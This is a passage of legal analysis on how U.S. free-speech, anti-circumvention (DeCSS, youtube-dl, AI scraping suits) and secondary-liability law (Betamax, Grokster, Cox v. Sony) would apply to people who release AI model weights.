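Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to settle at what stage courts should consider a program's function. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and the government must then justify restricting it. Under the Third Circuit's test, a publisher must first show that the code is expressive, or lose before the government has to justify the restriction. The company objects that publishers of unfamiliar technology will need expert-level explanations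 before a case has properly begun. Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted its test in *CTRLPew v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the necessary facts.

The two appeals courts disagree, though perhaps by less than the petitioners suggest. *Junger* concerned source code that a professor had written to explain computing, and the Sixth Circuit might not extend it to printer files. A court that followed *Junger* could also uphold New Jersey's law under intermediate scrutiny. The courts differ mainly on who has to produce evidence first. New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition, but the justices requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December, the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether the Supreme Court would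 hear the case.

### Can anyone read the weights?

Rozenshtein applies the same reasoning to AI. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. Since people mainly use weights to make a computer produce answers, Rozenshtein classes them with object code. He does not question that the research papers and source code behind a model are protected.

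He later developed the argument with the law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. They pointed out that no human writes the weights either, and that leading experts had needed months of work and a lot of computing even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. On this view, the First Amendment would permit most controls on weights because they would restrict hardly any human expression.

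In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) quotes that passage but comes to the opposite conclusion. Paradis, a lawyer who also lectures at Columbia, regards a language model's weights as data, not instructions. The weights represent the training text, which the developer chose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do the compiling. Paradis makes this claim only for language models and assumes that a protein-folding model has whatever protection scientific data has.

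Paradis also answers the objection that weights are unreadable. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in an optical fibre, yet the First Amendment protects the music and messages they carry. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks speech must be legible in its raw form, but it does less to show that weights are speech. A CD player plays a song that somebody recorded, while a language model generates text that depends on the user's prompt and that nobody at the company composed. Paradis accepts that a model abstracts its source material far more than ordinary compression does, but in 2024 he could find no doctrine that made the difference matter. The Third Circuit's test probably makes it matter, because it requires a court to ask who is communicating and what.

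Better tools for inspecting models would not necessarily change the answer. Researchers already learn from probing weights, but much of what they learn is how the model works, so Kerr's padlock comparison still applies. Purpose and audience may matter more. A university group that posts a small model so that colleagues can check a finding has a stronger claim to be communicating than a company that distributes a product to millions of users.

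Paradis's case for strict scrutiny is weaker than his case for First Amendment coverage. Karn argued that his disk was "pure speech" and that strict scrutiny therefore applied. Judge Richey replied that the level of scrutiny depends on the government's reason for the rule, not the form of the expression. A limit on models above a certain size applies regardless of the opinions they express, so a judge who followed Richey would use intermediate scrutiny.

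Rules based on what a model can do are harder to classify. A court could separate the function of DeCSS, which was to decrypt discs, from any ideas in the code, but the function of a language model is to produce language. A ban on models that can explain how to make a nerve agent depends on the content of the explanation, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government could still win. Paradis himself notes that laws restricting speech have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national security cases, and he sees legal support for banning AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

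### The users' side of the argument

A releaser might do better to rely on the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though he does not regard its object code as speech. A ban on weights might similarly violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He answers that most people use closed or hosted models and do not need the weights. That is a fair answer for most people, but not for a hospital that must keep patient records on its own machines, or a user who depends on a model that its host has withdrawn.

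This argument is strongest if a model's answers are speech, which is also disputed. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that these answers are protected because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source and because developers make expressive choices about training data and guardrails. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Salib agrees that there is no protected speaker but would still give users some protection. He compares rules on AI output to rules on loudspeakers, which burden speech indirectly and which courts review less strictly.

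In an early ruling against a developer, a federal trial judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold, at that stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was a suit over a teenager's death and concerned a hosted service. The ruling does not bind other courts.

### What the defence offers a releaser

For now the First Amendment gives a releaser a better argument against a badly designed licensing rule than against regulation in general. The reasoning in *Bernstein* would be most useful against an official who could block a release at will, perhaps with an unexplained letter like the one Anthropic received about its hosted models in June 2026. But the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, so a judge would be free to ignore it. Even the *Bernstein* majority required "a close enough nexus to expression", so the releaser would have to show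 that publishing weights expresses something. Congress could meet most of that court's objections by writing clear criteria, a firm deadline and judicial review into the law.

The releaser's location would matter too. In Ohio, *Junger* is binding on source code, and a releaser would have to persuade the judge to extend it to weights. In New Jersey, a releaser would need to explain in detail in the complaint who studies the weights and what they learn. If a releaser argues that equally capable models are already available abroad, a court anywhere may respond, as one did to Karn, that the risk is for the President to judge. A Chinese laboratory would have trouble claiming First Amendment rights for what it publishes from China, so users or hosting companies in the United States would probably have to bring any challenge to an American ban on its models.

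## Bans on tools that break copy protection: DeCSS and youtube-dl

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which survived a First Amendment challenge in *Corley*, bans supplying tools that bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2000, film studios used it to win a permanent order keeping DeCSS off a magazine's website. In 2020, the recording industry invoked it against youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, but the program returned to GitHub after 24 days with a few lines changed.

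### The three tests

Congress had two kinds of lock in mind when it passed the DMCA in 1998. An access control stops people from reaching a work without permission, as a password does. A copy control lets people watch or listen but stops them from making copies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that the law treats the two differently:

| Type of lock | Getting past it | Supplying a tool to get past it |
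|---|---|---|
| Access control | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Copy control | Not covered by section 1201, though the copying may infringe copyright | Unlawful |

The statute's word for supplying is "traffic", which includes making a tool or offering it to the public, so a maintainer who gives a program away can still break the law. A tool is unlawful if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily to get past a lock.
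- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from getting past a lock.
- Its supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for getting past a lock.

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the big record labels, argues that Yout, a website for saving YouTube videos, meets all three. According to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, the RIAA says that Yout exists to make local copies, earns its revenue from doing so, and advertises itself as a stream recorder under a name that is the first four letters of "YouTube".

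None of these tests depends on what users do with the tool. The supplier can be liable even if the only person who downloads it is a film teacher who needs a ten-second clip for a class. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups such as film teachers from the ban on breaking access controls. The Librarian cannot grant exemptions from the ban on supplying tools, so an exempt teacher may be allowed to use a program that no one can lawfully give her.

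Appeals courts disagree about whether an anti-circumvention claim requires a link to copyright infringement. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, quote the Ninth Circuit's view that "Congress intended to prohibit even non-infringing circumvention". The Federal Circuit, in a 2004 case about garage-door openers, required a link between the access and infringement. But it asked only whether the product facilitated infringement, not whether a particular customer had infringed.

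A copyright owner can ask a court to order the supplier of a tool to stop and to award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each tool or offer. Supplying a tool is a crime only if the supplier acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. An unpaid maintainer therefore faces a greater risk of being sued than of being prosecuted.

### How DeCSS opened a DVD

Studios scrambled their DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Every licensed player contained a secret player key. Each disc held a disc key, encrypted separately for each of several hundred player keys so that any licensed player could recover it. The disc key decrypted a title key, which decrypted the film. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) licensed CSS only to manufacturers who agreed that their players would not make copies.

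In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a licensed software DVD player and found its decryption key. The next month Johansen posted DeCSS, a program that used the key to save an unscrambled copy of a DVD's film on the user's computer. Johansen said they wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, which had no licensed player at the time.

### The order against posting and linking

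The magazine *2600* posted DeCSS with an article about it in November 1999, and eight studios sued in January 2000. Two other defendants settled, according to the final judgment by the trial judge, Kaplan (2000). In his main opinion, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, Kaplan found that DeCSS was designed primarily to circumvent copy protection, because all it did was decrypt CSS.

The magazine argued that CSS was too weak to count as an effective lock because its keys were only 40 bits long. But under the statute, as given in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, an access control is effective if it ordinarily requires information or a process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. How hard the control is to break doesn't matter. A DVD player needed a licensed key, so CSS qualified.

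Kaplan also rejected the Linux argument. Section 1201 lets programmers break a lock to make one program work with another, but the magazine had not done that work, and DeCSS ran on Windows. Fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying, did not excuse supplying the tool. The magazine also could not rely on the Supreme Court's Betamax ruling, which protected sellers of video recorders with substantial lawful uses, because the DMCA had created a separate wrong. The studios did not have to identify anyone who had pirated a film with DeCSS. Their expert showed that such piracy was possible by copying *Sleepless in Seattle* and trading it online for *The Matrix*.

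After Kaplan issued a temporary order in January 2000, *2600* took down its copies of DeCSS and linked to other people's instead, calling this electronic civil disobedience. By July its list had grown to nearly 500 sites. Kaplan banned these links too, but he worried that a broad rule would frighten people out of linking to anything, so he required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and created the link to spread the program.

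By then an order against one magazine could do little to stop DeCSS from spreading. Kaplan issued it anyway, reasoning that refusing would reward people for spreading an unlawful tool before a court could act. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld the bans on posting and linking, and *2600* decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

### Bunner and the Norwegian trials

Wide circulation mattered under trade-secret law. In December 1999 the DVD CCA sued dozens of people in California state court, including Andrew Bunner, who had reposted DeCSS after reading about it online. The association argued that Johansen's group had obtained the player key by breaking a licence that forbade taking the software apart, and that anyone who reposted the code should have known this. A trial judge temporarily barred Bunner from posting it.

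In *DVD CCA v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allowed an injunction against posting DeCSS if trade-secret law supported it, and sent the case back to decide that question. In February 2004 an appeals court ruled that trade-secret law did not support the injunction. The DVD Copy Control Association had not shown that CSS was probably still a secret when Bunner posted DeCSS, because so many people had already published the program. The decision helps someone who reposts leaked code, but not the person who leaks it, and it gives no protection against a section 1201 claim.

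Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen in January 2002 under a criminal law against breaking into other people's data, after complaints from the film industry. Norway did not yet have an equivalent of section 1201. The Oslo City Court acquitted him in January 2003 because a person who buys a DVD is entitled to the data on it, even if he plays it in a way the studio dislikes. The prosecutors also had no proof that anyone had used DeCSS on a pirated film. An appeals court retried the case and acquitted him in December 2003, and the prosecutors took it no further.

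The acquittals are weak evidence of how Johansen would have fared under a ban on tools. The Oslo court mainly considered whether he had a right to the data, and Kaplan had already held that buying a disc does not authorise anyone to decrypt it. Norway passed its own ban on circumvention tools in 2005.

### What the DeCSS orders achieved

Programmers treated the orders as a challenge. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions of the descrambling code, including a poem in haiku form, a song and a T-shirt. Two programmers at MIT wrote a version in seven short lines. Another programmer found a prime number whose binary form is a compressed copy of the source code. The free VLC media player still opens scrambled DVDs with a separately written library from France.

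Section 1201 was much more effective against companies. 321 Studios, a Missouri company, sold a popular program for backing up DVDs and argued that decrypting CSS was only a small part of what the program did. A federal judge in California ruled against the company in February 2004, noting that the statute covers a "component, or part thereof" as well as a whole product. The company closed that August. As with PGP, the law greatly limited what an ordinary shop could sell but did little to stop people who were willing to search for a free program.

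### The notice against youtube-dl

youtube-dl is a free program that volunteers began in the 2000s. A user types a command followed by the address of a video, and the program saves the file. By 2020 it worked with more than a thousand sites. Journalists used it to preserve footage that might disappear, and people with slow connections used it to watch videos offline. It could also copy a pop song.

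On 23 October 2020 the RIAA sent GitHub a notice demanding that it remove youtube-dl and more than a dozen copies. The RIAA claimed that youtube-dl was an unlawful circumvention tool. Most DMCA notices identify infringing copies of copyrighted works, but youtube-dl contained no music. GitHub complied the same day, although Section 1201 has no takedown procedure and gives developers no formal way to contest such a claim.

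The RIAA's main evidence of youtube-dl's purpose came from its test cases, which are sample inputs with known results that maintainers run to check that a change hasn't broken anything. Several linked to music videos, including Taylor Swift's "Shake It Off", Justin Timberlake's "Tunnel Vision" and Icona Pop's "I Love It". The RIAA treated these as examples of what the program was for. The maintainers had a technical reason to test such videos, because YouTube delivered some of them differently from ordinary uploads. But choosing famous songs was careless, because it gave lawyers something to quote under the design test.

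### Is the rolling cipher a lock?

The larger dispute was about what the RIAA called YouTube's "rolling cipher". When a browser opens a video page, YouTube sends a scrambled string of characters and a script for unscrambling it. The script might turn "abcdef" into "fedcba" by reversing it, then into "defcba" by swapping two characters, then into "fcba" by dropping two. The browser adds the result, called a signature, to the address of the video file, and YouTube's server delivers the file only if the signature is right. YouTube changes the script from time to time.

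In the RIAA's view, this mechanism keeps the public from accessing the file, and youtube-dl circumvents it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented the maintainers, replied in a letter to GitHub on 16 November 2020. It said that youtube-dl runs the same script that YouTube sends to every browser, uses no secret key and does not decrypt the video. EFF compared the signature to the door in *The Lord of the Rings* whose inscription tells travellers to say "friend" and enter. The tests streamed only a few seconds of each song and left no permanent copy.

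EFF had a good point about keys. CSS depended on secrets that manufacturers received only if they accepted a licence, while YouTube gives its script to anyone who visits the page. But YouTube evidently did not intend the script for making permanent copies, and section 1201 does not require a lock to be strong or secret.

GitHub restored youtube-dl the same day. The project had replaced the song tests but kept the code that computed the signature. GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023) attributes the reversal to developers' objections and new facts about how the program worked.

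GitHub also changed how it handles claims under section 1201. Technical experts now check whether the project gets past a lock, and lawyers check whether the claim goes beyond what the statute covers. If the answer is unclear, GitHub leaves the project up. If the claim seems valid, GitHub tries to give the maintainer a chance to respond or change the code before it removes anything. It also put $1 million into a fund for developers facing unwarranted claims. These are GitHub's own promises, and other hosts can take a different approach.

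### The case against Uberspace

The record companies Sony, Universal and Warner had meanwhile sued Uberspace, a small German company that hosted youtube-dl's website. The site described the program and linked to its code on GitHub. In March 2023 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered Uberspace to take the site down. The court considered the rolling cipher effective copy protection because it stopped the average user from saving a video, even though a programmer could get past it.

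German copyright law, which follows a European Union directive, has three tests much like those in section 1201. It distinguishes less sharply between access and copying, because it protects technical measures meant to prevent any use that the copyright owner has not authorised. That made it easier to treat a freely viewable video as protected by a technical measure.

Uberspace appealed to Hamburg's Higher Regional Court. While the appeal was pending, the record companies enforced the order by putting up a security deposit, and the website went offline in summer 2023. GitHub continued to host the code. The Hamburg ruling does not bind even other German courts, but it shows that a developer who persuades one host to keep a project online can still lose another host.

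### AI companies as downloaders

In the United States, the question EFF raised in 2020 reached the courts mostly through lawsuits brought by others. Yout sued the RIAA in 2020 for a declaration that its service was lawful, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled against it in its 2022 *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) explains that the judge relied partly on the absence of a download button and on YouTube's terms of service. Neither is convincing as copy protection, since a missing button does not prevent downloading.

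Yout appealed. It argued that anyone with a browser can reach YouTube's videos, and the RIAA replied that the right to watch a stream does not include a right to download the file (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). The Second Circuit had not ruled by May 2026, more than three years after the trial judge did. Its decision would bind the New York trial judges hearing several of the newer suits.

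By May 2026, Chambers had counted more than twenty suits claiming that defendants violated section 1201 by using automated tools to collect YouTube videos and other web data. Many of the defendants wanted the material to train AI models. The copyright owners rely on the ban on breaking access controls because they are suing the people who used the tools, not the maintainers who wrote them.

AI companies accused of bypassing copy protection can raise a defence that no tool maker has. Udio, which makes a music generator, argued that the rolling cipher is only a copy control, and section 1201 does not forbid bypassing a copy control. *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Hellerstein, 2026) let the record companies' claim proceed in April because the complaint did not explain the technology well enough to decide the question. Udio can raise the argument again once there is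 evidence.

Another music generator, Suno, lost a similar argument in August. It had admitted using youtube-dl and its successor, yt-dlp, to collect recordings from YouTube. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, compared YouTube to a DVD. Studios allow anyone with a licensed player to watch a disc, but a person who decrypts it another way still circumvents the access control. Saylor wrote that, by Suno's logic, CSS would stop being an access control if studios included a free player with every disc.

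Saylor recognised two limits. A measure does not control access to a work if it blocks one route and leaves another open. Someone who uses the authorised process does not circumvent the measure, even without permission to use that process. Saylor could not yet tell whether youtube-dl and yt-dlp use the process YouTube provides or bypass it, the question EFF's letter raised.

Other judges have allowed similar claims to continue. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) report rulings in August and October, and Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports another in New York. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that a California judge found it plausible that TikTok's owner had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. These rulings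 only allow the complaints to proceed, and none finally decides whether the rolling cipher is an access control.

McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, warns that such rulings still do damage, citing *Cordova v. Huneault*, a January ruling that let a similar claim proceed over copied YouTube videos. Most websites now use changing tokens, signed addresses and bot filters, so treating them all as locks would give a platform's preferences the force of federal law. Some judges have set limits. In December 2025 a New York judge dismissed a claim against OpenAI over robots.txt, likening it to a "keep off the grass" sign because websites use the file only to ask automated visitors to stay away.

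SerpApi sells access to Google search results, which it collects automatically despite SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots. Google and Reddit both sued the company. Masnick and Dark Helmet's *dmca 1201* reports that a California judge dismissed Google's suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to try again. A New York court let Reddit's claim that SerpApi trafficked in a circumvention tool proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to the complaints, because Reddit described its agreement with Google in detail, while Google said little about the terms on which it held other people's content.

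The cases against AI companies could affect the maintainers of yt-dlp, although nobody in them is suing the project. If a court finds that the rolling cipher is an access control and that yt-dlp bypasses it, both the AI company and the maintainers face liability. If the cipher is only a copy control, the AI company escapes the section 1201 claim, but the maintainers may not, because supplying tools to bypass either kind of control is unlawful. A finding that yt-dlp only does what a browser does would protect both.

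### Why the outcomes differed

DeCSS and youtube-dl were both free programs that saved copies of films or music, and both had lawful uses. DeCSS had one function, and it depended on a key taken from a licensed player. youtube-dl worked with many sites, most of which used nothing like the rolling cipher, and it ran a script that YouTube sent to every visitor. These differences gave youtube-dl a better case under the design and commercial-use tests, though under the 321 Studios ruling a court could examine the signature code by itself.

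The two cases also differ in who decided them. A judge heard evidence about DeCSS and issued an order that *2600* had to obey. GitHub reinstated youtube-dl after a public outcry, with help from EFF, and the RIAA did not sue the maintainers to test that decision, so youtube-dl's return is not a precedent. A court might have regarded the removal of the song tests as cosmetic, because it took away evidence of purpose but left the program able to do everything the RIAA had complained about.

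### What a ban based on purpose would mean for a model

The word "technology" in section 1201 is broad enough to cover model weights, but a general-purpose model would probably pass all three tests. Its developer trains it to write, translate and program, and these uses are commercially significant. The model may be able to write a DVD descrambler on request, but that does not make descrambling its primary purpose. The releaser would mainly have to be careful about marketing. A launch demonstration in which the model strips the protection from a streaming service would be much more damaging evidence than a list of songs in a test file. A developer who collected training videos with yt-dlp could still be liable for the downloading, whether or not it published the weights.

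A version fine-tuned to break video locks would be legally closer to DeCSS. Its publisher would find it hard to deny that purpose, because the fine-tuning data would consist largely of examples of broken locks. Developers often distribute fine-tuning as an adapter, a small separate file of changes to the weights, and a court could judge that file by itself, as the California judge did with the decryption part of the backup program. Whoever released the original model would normally not be liable unless they had worked with the fine-tuner, because the original model would still have other purposes.

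If a legislature applied the same tests to models that help with other kinds of harm, the tests would again catch specialised models and spare general ones, however capable. A general model that writes excellent malware would pass, while a small model that a university fine-tuned to produce malware samples for testing antivirus software might fail. The small model is free and has few users, so the university would struggle to show a commercially significant use. A criminal with the general model's weights could fine-tune a private copy and never publish it.

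## Knowledge and intent: from the Betamax recorder to Cox v. Sony

American courts start with the Supreme Court's 1984 Betamax ruling in an ordinary copyright suit over what people do with a tool, though the ruling did not help *2600*. In March 2026 the Court relied on it to reject a claim for which a jury had awarded $1 billion.

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so judges have built two forms of secondary liability from older law. Vicarious liability applies to someone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even without knowing about it. An example is the owner of a dance hall where bands play unlicensed songs. Contributory liability applies to someone who helps or encourages the infringement, and most of the dispute over it has been about what that person must know or intend.

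Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the contributory liability rule to a 1911 case about an unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur*. The Supreme Court held the film's producer liable for the theatres' screenings because it had advertised the film for that use. The Court added that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans would not be enough for liability.

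### The Betamax recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to tape television programmes. Sony knew that some customers would infringe copyright, but it had no dealings with them after the sale and could not tell which ones. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. The justices had first voted five to four for the studios, but Justice O'Connor changed sides after they heard the case a second time.

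The majority borrowed a rule from patent law. Selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax qualified because people could record a programme and watch it later. Some copyright owners, including the big sports leagues, did not object to this, and the Court held that it was fair use even when the owner did object. The test depends on what a product can do, so a supplier may pass it even if many customers break the law.

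### Grokster and the evidence of intent

In the early 2000s, Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let users copy music and films from one another's computers. Napster, an earlier service, had kept a central index of its users' files and closed after a court ordered it to block the infringing ones. The new programs had no central index, so the companies could not control the software after people downloaded it. The Ninth Circuit held that the Betamax rule protected both companies because their programs had lawful uses.

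The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It explained that the Betamax rule stops a court from presuming bad intent just because a supplier distributes a useful product knowing that some people misuse it, but doesn't require the court to ignore other evidence that the supplier wanted the misuse. Under the doctrine of inducement, a company that distributes a product and takes active steps to encourage infringement is liable for the infringement that results, even if the product also has lawful uses.

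The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies had courted former Napster users, whose demand for free music was well known. Neither had tried to develop a filter for copyrighted files. Both sold advertising, so their income rose with use of the software, and most of that use was infringing. The Court said the lack of a filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent. Grokster settled and shut down that November, and StreamCast lost in the trial court the next year.

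The justices disagreed about how much lawful use is "substantial". Justice Breyer, writing for three of them, thought about 10% was enough, since the share of authorised recording in the Betamax case had been similar. Justice Ginsburg, also writing for three, found the evidence of lawful use too weak. The Court has never set a percentage.

### A nightclub attack and a gun pipeline

Outside copyright, courts usually apply the law of aiding and abetting to the same problem. In 2017 an ISIS gunman killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets American victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives the attackers substantial help. The family argued that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their sites but did too little to remove it, and that they recommended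 its posts to users.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family could not show that the companies had meant to help with the attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes Justice Thomas's concern that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable "for any misuse of their goods and services".

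Mexico tried to get around this difficulty by alleging more specific knowledge. It sued seven American gun companies, claiming they knew which dealers sold to traffickers for the drug cartels and kept supplying those dealers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (FindLaw, 2025), Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, had "little doubt" that some illegal sales take place and that the manufacturers know it. But the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not directly to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the dealers or any particular illegal sale. The Court considered knowing that some unidentified dealers break the law to be indifference rather than assistance.

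Mexico also said the manufacturers had aimed some designs, such as a Colt pistol called "El Jefe" (The Boss), at the cartels. Kagan answered that law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like these guns too. The opinion contrasts the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case, which had sold huge quantities of morphine to a particular lawbreaking doctor and actively encouraged him to buy more.

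### 163,148 notices

The record companies that sued Cox Communications had much more specific evidence than Mexico had. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. The record companies, led by Sony, hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal file-sharing to particular internet connections, and MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Cox warned subscribers, suspended service if notices continued, and considered cutting a subscriber off after 13 notices. In that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also produced messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and put revenue first. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

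A jury found Cox liable for infringement of 10,017 songs and recordings and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 each. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether they infringed or not. It upheld the contributory claim because Cox kept serving people it knew would infringe, and ordered a new trial on damages.

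In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes, so Cox was not contributorily liable for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it.

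Sony replied that this would make the DMCA's safe harbour pointless. The safe harbour protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and Sony argued that Congress would hardly have offered that protection if providers faced no liability for serving those customers. Thomas answered that the safe harbour only adds a defence and does not make anyone liable.

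### What counts as intent

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that there are only two ways to prove intent. *Grokster* had expressly left room for other rules based on fault, and she would have applied the law of aiding and abetting, which lets a court infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable for the shooting even if they didn't want anyone to be hurt.

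Sotomayor thought Cox did not know enough to meet that standard. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be any member of a household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A connection to a hospital or a university residence might have thousands of users. But she objected that the majority's rule would protect a provider even if a new customer told it that his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy.

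Many scholars share her doubts about the reasoning. Ochoa finds "nothing more than assertion" in the majority's claim that there are only two routes to liability. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had also held suppliers liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Thomas took the two routes from Justice Ginsburg's opinion in *Grokster*, which did not call them the only ones. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) write in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". The law often treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain, and Thomas's two routes leave out this kind of intent.

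Cotropia and Gibson nevertheless defend the outcome. They accept that Sotomayor's self-confessed pirate could get an internet connection, but point out that he could also get electricity from the power company and cables from an electronics shop. The critics seem to read the earlier cases correctly, but Cotropia and Gibson make a good practical case for a rule that does not make utilities investigate their customers. Heymann (2026) warns in *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* that a rule can be simple to state and complicated to apply. Ochoa expects copyright owners to argue that knowledge of particular infringements is itself evidence of inducement, and notes that one court has already distinguished *Cox*.

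Ochoa's other objection, which matters more for open-weight models, is that the majority should have treated a continuing service differently from a product. Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, while Cox could end its relationship with a subscriber at any time. Someone who publishes weights is in much the same position as Sony was, so even a court that accepted this criticism would have little reason to hold them liable for knowing that some users infringe. A company that offers a hosted model has more to gain from *Cox*, because it can close users' accounts. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement.

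### Three releasers

Suppose a laboratory publishes a general model that can write, translate, program and draw. Some users make unlicensed posters of film characters with it and sell them, and others use it to write fraudulent emails. The film studio's claim over the posters would fail under *Cox* if the laboratory had not encouraged such copying, because the model has many lawful uses. The victims of the emails would have to rely on aiding and abetting, and they would have the same trouble as Mexico, because the laboratory gave everyone the same file and does not know who the fraudsters are. *Cox* would not protect the laboratory against a claim that it infringed copyright itself by copying the studio's films to train the model.

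A second releaser publishes an identical model but advertises it on a forum for fraudsters as a way to write convincing fake bank messages. *Cox* and *Grokster* are copyright cases, so they would be only persuasive authority here, but the law of aiding and abetting leads to a similar result. The advertisement is an active step and evidence that the releaser wanted the frauds to succeed. A victim or prosecutor would still have to connect it to an actual fraud. A vaguer sales pitch would be harder to use as evidence. Calling a model "uncensored" may attract criminals, but it also attracts novelists and security researchers, much as the El Jefe pistol may appeal to lawful buyers.

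The third releaser fine-tunes a model on one studio's posters to produce unlicensed copies, and publishes the result. This looks like a product tailored to infringement, but the releaser has a possible defence. Fine-tuning rarely erases everything else a model can do, and a model that still writes good business letters is arguably "capable" of substantial lawful use. The studio could ask the court to judge the fine-tuning file separately from the original model. It could also argue inducement, using the choice of training images and the description on the download page as evidence. It might not need to prove secondary liability, since the releaser copied the posters to train the model.

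### Where other rules apply

*Cox* binds every American court on contributory copyright infringement, but it does not change the law on vicarious liability. Vicarious liability is a small risk for most releasers, who cannot supervise people running the weights on their own machines. Under a stricter trademark test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1982, a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that test.

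In other civil cases, the statute's wording can decide the matter before anyone considers intent. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (June 2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped China find and persecute them. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue for aiding and abetting under either statute they relied on. One creates a right to sue torturers but does not mention their helpers, and the Court refused to create new rights to sue under the other.

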